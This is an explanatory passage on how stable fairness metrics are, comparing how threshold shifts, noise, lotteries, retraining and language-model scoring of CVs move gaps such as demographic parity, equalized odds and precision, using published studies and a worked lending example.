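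Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, recommends against ratios. The survey tested several measures on simulated data with a known amount of discrimination, using 10,000 people at a time and averaging over 100 runs. When positive decisions were rare, ratios could show high discrimination in data that contained almost none. Ratios are also lopsided. Total discrimination against the protected group gives an impact ratio of 0, while total discrimination in its favour gives infinity. (Taking the logarithm would cure the lopsidedness but not the sensitivity.)

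The plain difference also had a weakness in these simulations. If 90% of people belong to the protected group and 90% of all decisions are positive, the gap is only about 11 points even when every refusal falls on the protected group. Žliobaitė therefore prefers a normalised difference, which divides the gap by the largest gap possible with the same number of positive decisions. If all 582 of the lender's acceptances had gone to group A, the gap would have been 58.2 points, so the lender's actual gap of 9 points becomes 0.155. But when acceptances are few, normalising again means dividing by a small number. In the example with 20 and 2 acceptances, the normalised difference is 0.45, and one more acceptance in group B cuts it to 0.22.

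The choice between a difference and a ratio can reverse a ranking of models. In *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026) compared published results for five face recognition systems. On white faces, the least accurate system recognised 76.7% of women and 86.2% of men, and the most accurate recognised 95.8% and 98.8%. The least accurate system has the largest gap of the five, 9.6 points, but the smallest ratio of error rates, 1.69, while the most accurate has the smallest gap, 3.0 points, and the largest ratio, 3.46. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues note that the ratio has no stable value as both error rates approach zero, so the problem grows as systems improve. They propose ranking systems by how many test cases it would take to detect the difference. By that measure, the least biased is another of the five systems, with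 a gap of 3.1 points and a ratio of 1.74.

In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) calculated 26 metrics over 25 different splits into training and test data. Their results show how unsteady a ratio can be in practice. One of their models, trained on German credit data with a correction for bias, predicted good credit for about 97.5% of applicants, so it produced very few false negatives. The difference in false negative rates between men and women had an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) of 0.038, while the ratio of the same two rates had an interquartile range of 5.5. The researchers counted differences from −0.1 to 0.1 and ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 as fair. The spread of the difference was about a fifth of the width of its fair range, while the spread of the ratio was nearly 14 times the width of its fair range.

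A ratio shows relative disadvantage more clearly than a difference does. If one group is selected at a rate of 1% and another at 2%, the difference is only 1 point, but the first group has half the chance of selection. At such low rates, though, a stable estimate of the ratio requires data on far more people.

### Precision

When the lender raises its threshold, it removes some people from the accepted group, and precision changes according to how those people compare with the rest. Within one group, precision changes at the rate

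(f / R) × (precision − q)

where q is again the share of truly positive people at the threshold. Removing people who are worse risks than the average accepted applicant raises precision, and removing better ones lowers it. If they are exactly average, nothing changes.

For group A the rate is 2.0 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.6, so raising the threshold by 0.01 adds about 0.6 points to precision. For group B the rate is 6.1 × (0.732 − 0.80) = −0.42, so the same increase lowers precision by about 0.4 points. The precision gap therefore widens from 6.8 points to 7.9, much less than the true positive rate gap, which widens from 5 points to 9. Precision normally rises with the threshold, as it does in group A, because a useful score puts worse risks at the threshold than above it. It falls in group B because four of the five applicants near the threshold happened to be creditworthy.

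Precision becomes much less steady at high thresholds because it is calculated over accepted applicants, whose number shrinks as the threshold rises. Group B has 82 accepted applicants at a threshold of 0.50 and 77 at 0.51. Once only two remain, both creditworthy, accepting a third who is not would cut precision from 100% to 67%. The true positive rate is calculated over the group's 80 creditworthy applicants at every threshold, so an auditor knows in advance that changing the decision for one of them moves the rate by 1.25 percentage points.

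Precision depends on how common the outcome is in each group, and comparing it at many thresholds does not remove this dependence. The precision-recall curve, which is popular in medicine, plots precision against the true positive rate. It is therefore not meaningfully comparable between groups with different outcome rates, according to *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for examining how models perform on subgroups.

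### Taking the larger of two gaps

The lender's equalized odds figure is the larger of the true positive rate gap and the false positive rate gap. It rises from 5 to 9 points when the threshold moves to 0.51 because the true positive rate gap, the larger of the two, does. If one outcome is rare, the gap measured among people with that outcome moves in the largest steps and will often be the larger of the two by chance. The equalized odds figure is then as unstable as that gap.

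The equalized odds figure can also switch from one gap to the other. If the lender accepted four more creditworthy applicants from group B, the true positive rate gap would close, but the equalized odds figure would fall only to 1.7 points, the size of the false positive rate gap. A reader who saw only the two summary figures would not know that they concern different people.

A metric that reports the larger of two gaps isn't always more variable than one that reports a single gap. If both true gaps were zero, and the measured gaps had independent, equally large, normally distributed errors, the larger absolute gap would vary no more than either one alone, but it would be 41% higher on average. A classifier judged by the larger gap fails if either gap exceeds the limit. If each gap has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the other, the classifier has a 19% chance of failing.

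Majumder and colleagues also use the average of the two gaps as a metric. One flip moves this average only half as far as it moves a single gap. But if the gaps keep their signs, +10 points and −10 points average to zero, so this steadier metric can be zero even when both gaps are large.

### Every possible confusion matrix

Brzezinski and colleagues studied the effect of small denominators without relying on a particular dataset or classifier. They generated all 553,270,671 ways in which 56 people can fall into the eight cells of two confusion matrices and calculated six metrics for each. Four are the demographic parity gap (which they call statistical parity) and the gaps in true positive rate (equal opportunity), false positive rate (predictive equality) and precision (positive predictive parity). The other two are the gaps in the share of correct decisions (accuracy equality) and in the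 share of refused people who are truly negative (negative predictive parity).

They then checked the distribution of each metric's values for eight properties, while varying the share of people whose true label is positive and the relative size of the groups. The metrics fell into pairs with identical results.

| Property | Accuracy equality, statistical parity | Equal opportunity, predictive equality | Positive and negative predictive parity |
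|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the share of positive people | no | no | no |
| Unaffected by relative group size | no | yes, apart from undefined values | no |
| Many distinct values at any proportions | yes | no | no |
| Symmetric around zero | yes | yes | no |
| Same distribution if the outcome shares are swapped | yes | no | no |
| Same distribution if the group sizes are swapped | yes | yes | no |
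| Steady chance of a gap of exactly zero | yes | no | no |
| Undefined values | only if a group is empty | if the relevant outcome is rare or group sizes are very unequal | if group sizes are very unequal |

Rare outcomes can make a classifier look fair as well as unfair. If each group has one truly positive person, the true positive rate gap can only be −1, 0 or 1. The gap is zero whenever the classifier makes the same prediction for both people, but this is very little evidence of how it would treat others.

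To see whether real classifiers behave this way, Brzezinski and colleagues compared men with women in subsets of 1,100 people from the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They varied the share of high earners from 1% to 99% in one series of subsets and the share of women in another. They trained six types of classifier on each subset, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and repeated this 50 times with new random splits into training and test data.

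Statistical parity and accuracy equality were the most stable metrics. Equal opportunity became unstable when high earners were rare, and predictive equality became unstable when low earners were rare. If 1% of a test set of about 363 people are high earners, it contains only three or four of them. The two predictive parity metrics were the least stable, because their denominators depend on the classifier's predictions as well as on the data. Changing the share of women affected all the metrics much less.

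The theoretical part of the study treats every confusion matrix as equally likely, including those of classifiers that are wrong about nearly everyone. Brzezinski and colleagues defend this choice as needing the fewest assumptions, and note that a classifier can be mostly wrong for a while after its data change. But the histograms only show what is possible, and don't give probabilities for a classifier that anyone would deploy. The small total of 56 people also exaggerates how often gaps are undefined or exactly zero.

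The experiment does not have these problems, but it uses a single dataset, and each subset had the same share of high earners among men as among women. It therefore leaves out the differences in outcome rates that affect selection rates and precision most. The 50 repetitions also change both the training and test data, so the ranking may not hold when only the threshold changes slightly. For instance, the lender's precision gap changed less than its true positive rate gap.

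### People far from the threshold

A small change in scores or the threshold can flip decisions only for people near the threshold, but a rate depends on everyone in its denominator. Suppose 120 more people apply from group B, none of them creditworthy and all with scores around 0.05. The lender refuses them all, and no other decision changes. Group B's false positive rate falls from 18.3% to 22 / 240 = 9.2%, which widens the gap from 1.7 points to 10.8. Its selection rate falls from 41% to 25.6%. Its true positive rate and precision do not change, because the new applicants are neither creditworthy nor accepted.

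Economists and statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, shows how much of a measured gap it can produce. Camp assumes that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in both groups, and that this chance rises with the score. Camp also assumes the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that the higher the score, the more common it is in one group relative to the other. Bell curves with different means and equal spreads, like those of groups C and D, have this property.

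Under these conditions, Camp proves that the group with the higher outcome rate has a higher selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate at every threshold that selects some people but not all. Its precision is at least as high as the other group's. The gap in at least one error rate also has a minimum size. Either the ratio of the groups' false negative rates is at least as large as the ratio of their outcome rates, or the ratio of their false positive rates is at least as large as the ratio of their negative outcome rates.

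The lender's figures fit this pattern. Group A has the higher share of creditworthy applicants and is ahead on all four rates. The false negative rates, 20% for group A and 25% for group B, differ by a factor of 1.25, as do the shares of creditworthy applicants, 50% for group A and 40% for group B.

Camp applies the result to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica found that the score's false positive rate was far higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Camp finds that the score roughly meets both conditions, so the shapes of the two groups' risk distributions already guaranteed such gaps. Camp then imagines a county where police unfairly arrest far more Black residents for minor offences. These extra defendants are low-risk, so they lower the false positive rate for Black defendants and make the algorithm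 look fairer.

Camp concludes that where risk distributions differ, these metrics can quantify unfairness poorly or not at all. This goes further than the theorem, because the theorem's conditions concern recorded outcomes. If police records overstate reoffending in one group, a score can match the records equally well in both groups and still overstate that group's risk. The result still shows that an error rate gap can change a great deal when the mix of applicants changes, even if nobody near the threshold is affected. Camp also warns against using the result as an excuse not to check a model for harm.

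### Comparing the metrics

In the table, f is a group's score density at the threshold, R is its selection rate, p is the share of its members who are truly positive, and q is that share among members who score at the threshold.

| Metric | Denominator in each group | What drives the sensitivity | When it is worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | everyone | f | small groups, or very different densities |
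| Impact ratio | everyone, then the higher selection rate | f / R | few people selected |
| True positive rate gap | truly positive people | f × q / p | few truly positive people |
| False positive rate gap | truly negative people | f × (1 − q) / (1 − p) | few truly negative people |
| Equalized odds, larger gap | truly positive or truly negative people | whichever gap is larger | either outcome is rare |
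| Precision gap | selected people | (f / R) × (precision − q) | few people selected |
| Accuracy gap | everyone | f × (1 − 2q) | small groups, or nearly everyone at the threshold has the same outcome |

A metric can be steady and still be the wrong one to use. The accuracy gap barely reacts when about half the people at the threshold are truly positive, because each threshold move then corrects about as many mistakes as it creates. But accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally. If a lender's only mistakes were refusing 40 creditworthy people in one group of 200 and accepting 40 uncreditworthy people in another group of 200, the accuracy gap would be zero.

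At the extreme, a metric can be steady because it hardly responds to anything. Majumder and colleagues tested four indices of inequality between groups that scarcely varied between runs. All seven of their datasets counted as fair on these indices, but six of the seven counted as unfair on most of the metrics based on selection and error rates. They consider a metric uninformative if it gives the same result whatever the data, and advise that auditors can leave such metrics out.

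## How far does measured fairness move when one fixed model's threshold or scores change?

A direct test would keep the model and test set fixed, raise the threshold by 0.01, and report every gap between groups before and after. Anyone with the saved scores could do this in seconds, but few such results have been published. Some experiments move the threshold much further than an organisation would. Others make realistically small changes but count flipped decisions, which is a poor measure of changes in the gap between groups because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

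### Sweeping a face recognition threshold

Alsayed varied the match threshold of FaceNet, a pretrained face recognition model, on the public photo dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild. As the threshold rose, the gap in false positive rates between groups approached zero, while the gap in false negative rates (the share of genuine matches that the system misses) approached 100 percentage points. At the highest thresholds, the model therefore came close to meeting the false positive condition of equalized odds while violating the false negative condition almost as much as possible.

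This was a large change. The text doesn't state where the sweep begins and ends, but a false negative rate gap near one means that the system misses almost every genuine match in one group and almost none in another. Nobody would choose to run a system at that threshold. The false positive rate gap was bound to fall, because a high enough threshold leaves no false matches in any group. Above the highest score, every group's false negative rate is 100%, so the false negative rate gap must also return to zero.

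The size of the false negative rate gap is puzzling. The photographs have no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A to F, G to L, and so on), and a model has no obvious reason to miss people in one part of the alphabet more often than in another. The gap may have arisen because one group had no genuine pairs in the test and the software recorded its undefined rate as 0. Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. At a threshold of 0.50, the first group has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3%, so its accuracy should be between 95% and 97%, but the paper gives 90%. One table also describes the false negative rate gap as low and fairly stable, perhaps because it covers a narrower range of thresholds. The experiment illustrates that two gaps can move in opposite directions, but the sizes it reports for them are not reliable.

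For thresholds close together, the paper gives only a "fairness disagreement index", which measures how differently the metrics rate and rank the groups. As the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in steps of 0.02, the index fell slightly, from 1.14 to 1.10 for the first model and from 1.05 to 0.99 for a second, ArcFace. The index rescales each metric before comparing it with the others, so every gap could halve without changing it, and these figures therefore don't show that the gaps were stable.

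A fairness result that holds across many thresholds may come from a different model at each threshold. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports that its training method improves fairness on COMPAS data at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9, but the experiments use a newly trained model for each threshold.

### Scoring the same CVs seven times

Scores can change even when the model, threshold and data stay the same. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same CV can receive a different score each time. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having four models score the same 572 CVs in seven runs. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are general-purpose language models. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

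Each model compared a CV with a job description by answering seven questions on topics such as skills and experience, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. They labelled a CV a fit if it scored at least 50. They counted a flip each time a CV's label differed from its most common label over the seven runs. For each of the 11 jobs, they also checked how many of the five CVs with the highest average scores were missing from the top five in a single run.

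| Model | Standard deviation of a CV's score | Flips at a cut-off of 50 | Top-five CVs missing from a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.50 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The experiment is realistic in that an employer who ran the model twice on the same candidates would see changes of about this size. The flip rate slightly understates these changes because it compares each run with the most common label rather than with another single run. If the errors are roughly normal, two single runs of GPT-6 Luna would disagree on about 8% of candidates.

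Ul Haq and colleagues then recounted the flips at every whole-number cut-off from 5 to 95. GPT-6 Luna had the highest flip rate at all 91 cut-offs, peaking at 6.0%. As the density rule predicts, flips were most common where many CVs scored near the cut-off. At cut-offs below 22 or above 73, where few did, the flip rates for JEV and GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 1.0%. The rule also accounts for most of the difference between models. At a cut-off of 50, there were 1.4 percentage points of flips per point of standard deviation for GPT-6 Luna and JEV, and 1.2 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

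GPT-6 Luna's shortlists look far less stable than its labels, but much of the contrast comes from the denominator. The 11 shortlists have 55 places, and 29.6% of 55 is about 16 CVs. Another 16 take their places, so about 32 CVs change status, which is 5.7% of the 572. (Ties for fifth place add to the turnover, because the language models' scores are coarser than JEV's.)

### From individual flips to group gaps

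Ul Haq and colleagues do not report how selection rates by group changed from run to run, and the original CVs contain no names. As a rough estimate, if half of the 572 CVs came from each of two groups and GPT-6 Luna's errors were independent and unrelated to group, the demographic parity gap would typically move by a little over 2 percentage points between runs. About 45 people would get a different label in a second run, but most of the changes within each group would cancel out. The gap would move less with a larger pool of CVs.

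To test for bias, the researchers added a line to the top of each CV that either stated a gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or gave a name that suggested one. They compared the new scores between groups. JEV's largest difference was 0.37 points out of 100, in favour of candidates described as African over those described as North American. This is small, but JEV's scores are steady enough that the researchers could distinguish it from chance. GPT-6 Luna had differences of up to 0.33 points, none of them statistically significant. Its random errors alone would produce differences of about 0.24 points between two averages over 572 CVs.

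An auditor could mistake random variation in the shortlists for bias. Half of the CVs in GPT-6 Luna's original top fives dropped out when the added line said that the candidate was Asian, but 38.9% dropped out when it said "White", and 29.6% were missing from an ordinary run with no added line. For GPT-6.1 Sol, adding a line pushed out between 3.7% and 14.8%, less than the 18.3% missing from an ordinary run.

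Rerunning a model does not reveal every kind of instability. Laya gives identical scores each time, but adding any line to a CV, even one describing a reference group, usually moved it down one or two places. The added line pushed 17.6% of shortlisted candidates described as male and 15.7% of those described as female off the shortlist. Although Laya's scores were perfectly repeatable, they were also barely better than chance at distinguishing suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

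### Adding noise to models adjusted for fairness

A model adjusted to have no gap might be more fragile than an ordinary one, since the adjustment relies on the groups' scores not changing. Small, Shao and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Robust is your Fair Model?* by adding random errors to the data given to trained models. They compared an unadjusted model with three kinds of adjustment. The first removes information correlated with group membership from the data before training, and the second builds a fairness constraint into training. The third, threshold optimisation, leaves the trained model unchanged and gives each group its own thresholds, as Hardt and colleagues proposed.

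The noise ranges from level 0 to level 10. At level 1, each categorical entry has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random draw from the same column, and each numerical entry gets a random error averaging one unit. At level 10, the chance is 10% and the average error is ten units. One of the datasets describes the incomes of 378,817 people in California and has eight categorical features. At level 1, about 8% of these people have at least one categorical entry redrawn, and at level 10 more than half do. Level 1 therefore resembles ordinary recording mistakes, at least for the categorical features. (The paper does not specify whether it rescales the numerical ones, which would change what "one unit" means.)

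On the income data, the demographic parity gap of the threshold-optimised model grew about 100-fold at level 1 and 27-fold at level 10. On COMPAS data, it grew roughly 20-fold under heavy noise. These multiples sound worse than they are because threshold optimisation had made the starting gap tiny. The plotted gaps on the income data reach only about 10 percentage points, so a hundredfold increase implies a starting gap of about a tenth of a point at most. Dividing by such a small number makes small changes look large, as it does in an impact ratio when hardly anyone is selected.

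The other models usually had smaller gaps under heavy noise than with clean data. Small and colleagues count this as robustness, and explain that strong noise makes the groups look more alike. But the noise also destroys information the model needs to predict well. A model that guesses at random has no gap, so a small gap at noise level 10 is little reason to prefer a model.

With threshold optimisation, the noise erases the difference between the groups' scores, but the thresholds that compensated for that difference remain. In the earlier example, groups C and D have average scores of 0.55 and 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Thresholds of 0.55 for C and 0.45 for D select half of each group, so the demographic parity gap is zero. If noise moved both averages to 0.50 and left the spread unchanged, the same thresholds would select 30.9% of C and 69.1% of D. The gap would be 38.3 points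 in favour of D, as large as the gap in favour of C when both groups face a threshold of 0.50 without noise. Small and colleagues prove more generally that, with extremely noisy data, the gap depends only on the groups' thresholds and any random element in the decision rule.

A much smaller shift, with C's average falling by 0.005 and D's rising by 0.005, would give the adjusted system a gap of 4.0 points. At a common threshold of 0.50, the same shift would narrow the gap by 3.6 points, from 38.3 to 34.7. Both gaps move by nearly the same amount, so the adjusted system looks more fragile mainly because its gap starts at zero and can only grow.

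Unlike the CV experiment, this one shows group gaps moving, and at a plausible noise level. On the income data, the false positive rate gap grew for all four models, including the unadjusted one, at some noise levels below 1. But the noise was added to the inputs, and the paper doesn't report how far the scores moved, so these figures don't show what a 0.01 change in score would do. The main results also use only one type of model per dataset, so the differences between datasets could come from the models.

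### Lotteries between two thresholds

Satisfying equalized odds exactly can require a lottery. Hardt and colleagues proposed giving each group a lower and an upper threshold. The system refuses everyone below the lower one, accepts everyone at or above the upper one, and accepts people in between at random, all with the same probability. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) object in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that the lottery treats nearly identical people very differently.

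In the researchers' example, based on US credit data, a white applicant with a credit score of 24.5 has no chance of a loan and one with a score of 25 has a 50% chance, although the first is only 1.03 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 also has a 50% chance, even though the applicant with a score of 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. Black applicants between their own two thresholds have a 97.2% chance, and no white applicant has exactly that chance. The researchers find the same pattern in COMPAS scores, where white men between two thresholds all have an 11.6% chance of a high-risk label, but those at the top of that range are almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom.

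Under an ordinary threshold, a change as small as half a point of credit score can raise the chance of a loan from 0% to 100%. A lottery splits that jump into two smaller ones, so neither is worse than the original.

Small and colleagues replace the flat lottery with curves on which the chance rises gradually from one threshold to the other. On both datasets, the remaining equalized odds gaps were below 0.03 percentage points with the flat lottery and with every curve, and accuracy hardly changed. The group metric therefore barely reflected whether similar people had similar chances. The chance can still change sharply along a curve. For white applicants, the chance of a loan changes by at most 3 to 9 percentage points per point of credit score, depending on the curve, but for Black applicants it can change by up to 42 percentage points.

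The study doesn't test what happens to the group gaps when the scores themselves shift, but the effect is easy to work out. If the thresholds are t₀ and t₁ and the chance between them is p, then

expected selection rate = p × R(t₀) + (1 − p) × R(t₁)

where R(t) is the share of the group scoring at least t. If every score in the group rises by a small amount d, the expected selection rate rises by about

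d × [p × f(t₀) + (1 − p) × f(t₁)]

where f is the score density. The lottery's sensitivity is a weighted average of the densities at the two thresholds, so it is no more sensitive than a single threshold placed at the denser of the two. A gradual curve averages over the whole range in between. This helps when many people share one score, because a slight shift can no longer change all their decisions at once. Rudoler and colleagues likewise mention smooth approximations to the threshold as a way to extend their confidence intervals, but leave the work for later.

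A lottery also adds some random variation. Suppose 40 of the lender's 200 applicants in group B fell between two thresholds and each had a 50% chance of acceptance. The number accepted would typically differ from 20 by about three, changing the group's selection rate by about 1.6 percentage points, even if the scores and thresholds stayed the same. An auditor can remove this variation by averaging the applicants' chances of acceptance instead of counting the results of one draw.

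### Mistaking a changed operating point for a fairness effect

When two systems use different thresholds, a comparison of their fairness can confuse the effect of the thresholds with the effect of other differences between the systems. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found this in an audit of several adjustment methods. The audit used US census survey data to compare an unadjusted model with adjusted versions at predicting income, employment, public health coverage and whether people had moved home. It also examined groups defined by both race and sex.

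Threshold optimisation cut the equalized odds gap between these combined groups by 8.7 points, but the lowest accuracy of any group fell by 13.3 points, so the method seemed to have harmed the people it should have helped. However, the unadjusted model used its default threshold, while the optimiser chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Tomar therefore repeated the comparison using balanced accuracy.

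| Threshold optimisation compared with the unadjusted model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fall for the whole population | 13.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Fall in the lowest figure for any race–sex group | 13.3 points | 3.2 points |
| Improvements in a race or sex gap that came with harm to a race–sex group | 94.2% | 74.6% |

Tomar concludes that much of the apparent harm to the worst-off group was a shift in operating point. When the lowest group figure fell, it typically fell 0.6 points more than the population's in accuracy, but 3.6 points less in balanced accuracy. An auditor could therefore report that the worst-off group lost slightly more than the population if they used accuracy, or less if they used balanced accuracy.

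Accuracy and balanced accuracy can diverge this much without any fairness adjustment. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are actually positive. At a high threshold, a classifier selects 20 of them and 9 of the other 900. Its accuracy is 91.1% and its balanced accuracy is 59.5%. At a lower threshold, the same classifier selects 70 of the 100 and 180 of the 900, so its accuracy drops to 79.0% while its balanced accuracy rises to 75.0%.

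Balanced accuracy can change with the threshold, as the example shows, although Tomar treats it as unaffected by the difference in operating points. It only removes the advantage that plain accuracy gives to a classifier that favours the more common outcome, so the remaining 3.2-point fall may partly reflect the change in thresholds. Explaining the larger fall in accuracy doesn't make it harmless either. In the example, the lower threshold wrongly selects 171 more people. Whether this is worse than missing 50 more truly positive people depends on how much each mistake harms the people affected.

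Tomar also examined improvements in a race or sex gap where the optimised model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the unadjusted model's. Only 256 improvements (1.7%) met this condition. Of these, 61.7% came with harm to a race–sex group (confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%). The same test flagged 55.0% of cases when two unadjusted models differed only in the random seed, which also changed the sample of data. The audit therefore could not distinguish the harm at similar accuracy from ordinary variation between runs.

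A cleaner comparison would first give the unadjusted model a common threshold chosen by the optimiser's own rule, then measure what separate group thresholds add. Apparent gains in fairness need the same precaution. If a developer introduced a fairness method for groups C and D while raising their common threshold from 0.50 to 0.65, the developer could credit the method with a fall of nearly 25 points in the demographic parity gap that came entirely from selecting fewer people.

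## How much does measured fairness vary when the same model is trained again?

Training a model twice by the same procedure rarely gives exactly the same scores. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, can determine a neural network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. A different sample of training data changes the scores too. In either case, some people with scores near the threshold get a different decision.

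Overall accuracy can stay almost the same when measured fairness changes. Suppose the lender retrains its model, and the new scores differ from the old ones by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.02. If applicants' scores are equally dense just below and just above the threshold, about 24 of the 1,200 applicants get a different decision. Some of these changes correct mistakes and others create them, so accuracy typically changes by only about a third of a percentage point. But about six of the changes affect group B's 80 creditworthy applicants, and the true positive rate gap typically moves by nearly 3 percentage points. Real retraining could move the gap further, because similar applicants' scores tend to shift together.

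### Self-consistency

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often retrained models disagree about the same person. They split each dataset into training and test data, then made 101 new training sets by bootstrapping the training data. Bootstrapping draws cases at random with replacement, so each set repeats some cases and omits others. They trained one model on each set and tested all 101 on the same cases, with a decision threshold of 0.5. For most datasets they repeated the procedure with ten different splits.

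Self-consistency is the chance that two of these models, picked at random, agree on a person. If B₁ of the B models give a positive prediction and B₀ give a negative one, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

The fraction is the share of model pairs whose predictions differ. If 81 of the 101 models predict that a defendant will reoffend and 20 predict the opposite, self-consistency is 1 − 3,240 / 10,100 = 0.68. If the models split 51 to 50, it is 0.495, the lowest possible value. It is below 0.7 when at least 19 models make the minority prediction. The formula does not use the actual outcome, so self-consistency can be 1 even when every model's prediction is wrong.

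With random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the test cases had self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which training cases happened to be in the sample. The distribution of self-consistency was nearly the same for white and non-white defendants. On the Adult income data, most people had self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

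Some of this inconsistency comes from the type of model. The random forests classified roughly 95% of their own COMPAS training cases correctly but only about 63% of new ones, which suggests that they had memorised details of their training sets. Logistic regression made slightly fewer errors on new cases, and only 23% of defendants had a self-consistency below 0.75 under it, compared with 54% under the forests. Bootstrapping also simulates a fresh sample of training data, so a company that retrained on its existing data with a new seed would probably see fewer predictions change.

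### Gaps in individual models

Averaged over all the random forests, the error rate on COMPAS was 36.9% for non-white defendants and 35.9% for white defendants, but some forests were far from this average. One misclassified 40.5% of non-white defendants and 31.5% of white defendants, while another misclassified 35.2% of non-white defendants and 42.2% of white defendants. Their overall error rates were 37.4% and 37.6%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either.

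Cooper and colleagues also trained 100,100 logistic regression models on COMPAS. The gaps again went in both directions, but skewed towards more false positives for non-white defendants. Large gaps were less common than small ones.

The difference between the two forests overstates the effect of retraining alone, because they come from different splits and so were tested on different cases. The three forests whose errors fell most heavily on white defendants all come from one split, and two of the three at the opposite extreme come from another split. If retraining were the main cause, the extremes would probably be spread more evenly across the splits.

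An earlier experiment, in *Robustness of Fairness*, isolated the effect of the test cases. Kamp, Zhao and Kutty trained logistic regression models on 5,000 COMPAS defendants, then resampled the 1,150 held-out defendants 800 times without retraining. For a model with race among its inputs, the standard deviation was 1.4 points for accuracy and 4.5 points for the true positive rate gap, which averaged 38.5 points. The gap varied more because each true positive rate is calculated from only one racial group's reoffenders, while accuracy is calculated from all 1,150 defendants.

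Adjusting this model for equal opportunity probably left its gap about as uncertain as before, even though the variance Kamp and colleagues reported fell from 20.5 to 8.1 squared points. Their measure drops the sign of the gap, which could account for the fall. If the true gap were zero and the sampling error still had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the unsigned gap would average 3.6 points and have a variance of about 7.5, close to the adjusted model's 3.8 and 8.1.

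### Are the benchmarks close to fair?

Cooper and colleagues propose that a system should abstain when its models disagree too much. Their simple version takes a majority vote of the 101 models but makes no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75, which happens when at least 15 models differ from the majority. A second version applies the same rule to 101 ensembles of models. It abstains less because ensembles agree with one another more often.

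The skipped cases tend to be hard to classify. On the Adult data, the simple version would have been wrong about close to 40% of the people it skipped, compared with 8% of those it classified. The error rate for single random forests was 17%.

Cooper and colleagues ran these methods on several benchmarks and concluded that predictions on most of them are close to fair once we account for this variation, even without a fairness method. They suspect that earlier researchers, who typically trained only a handful of models, often mistook variation between models for unfairness.

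The paper's evidence for this conclusion has a problem, because its tables don't follow its own definition of the false positive rate. The paper defines the rate as a share of truly negative people, but the false positive and false negative figures in its tables add up to the overall error rate, so both are shares of the whole group. For example, 18.0% of all non-white defendants were false positives under the random forests. The other figures imply that about 51% of non-white defendants did not reoffend, so the false positive rate was 18.0 / 51 = 35%. For white defendants it was 16.0 / 61 = 26%.

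| Random forests on COMPAS | Average single model, everyone judged | Simple version with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants judged | 100% | 46% |
| Gap in share predicted to reoffend | 13.0 points | 24.3 points |
| False positive gap, as published | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| False negative gap, as published | 0.9 points | 3.7 points |
| False positive rate gap, recalculated | 9 points | 10 points |
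| False negative rate gap, recalculated | 12 points | 27 points |

By the usual definitions, these models are not close to equalized odds. On the Adult data, the published false negative figures for random forests are 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men. Recalculated as a share of actual high earners, they are about 46% for women and 37% for men, which reverses the direction of the gap.

Gaps in selection rates don't depend on this correction, and several are large. Cooper and colleagues also released a package of US mortgage records, including 576,978 applications from Texas. Logistic regression predicted approval for 64.7% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 78.0% of others. With this much data and a simple model, only about 1% of applicants had a self-consistency below 0.75. The 13.3-point gap hardly differed between splits, so retraining variation cannot explain it.

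Averaging over models can also hide the gaps in individual models. If half of them favour one group by 8 points and half favour the other by 8, the average gap is zero, but every model has a gap of 8 points. A court that deploys one of those models exposes defendants to an 8-point gap. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single model that achieves the average, and they recommend the ensemble partly because an organisation could deploy it.

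An ensemble that abstains changes which people the fairness metric covers. On COMPAS, the simple version abstains on 54% of defendants. Someone else, probably a judge, decides those cases, and the published gaps don't include those decisions. Skipping unstable cases lowers the share of reoffenders among white defendants in the metric from 39% to 32%, while the share among non-white defendants stays at 49%. On the Adult data, the simple version skips 28% of men and 11% of women. The version that first combines models skips only 11% of COMPAS defendants, but its recalculated error rate gaps are still 13 and 17 points.

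The results support the warning against relying on a few models, especially with small datasets. They also show that a group metric can look stable while many individual decisions are arbitrary.

### Data order in neural networks

Training a neural network involves several sources of randomness. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated two of them, the initial weights and the order of the training data. A network adjusts its weights after each small batch of examples, and the computer normally reshuffles the examples before each new epoch, or full pass through the data.

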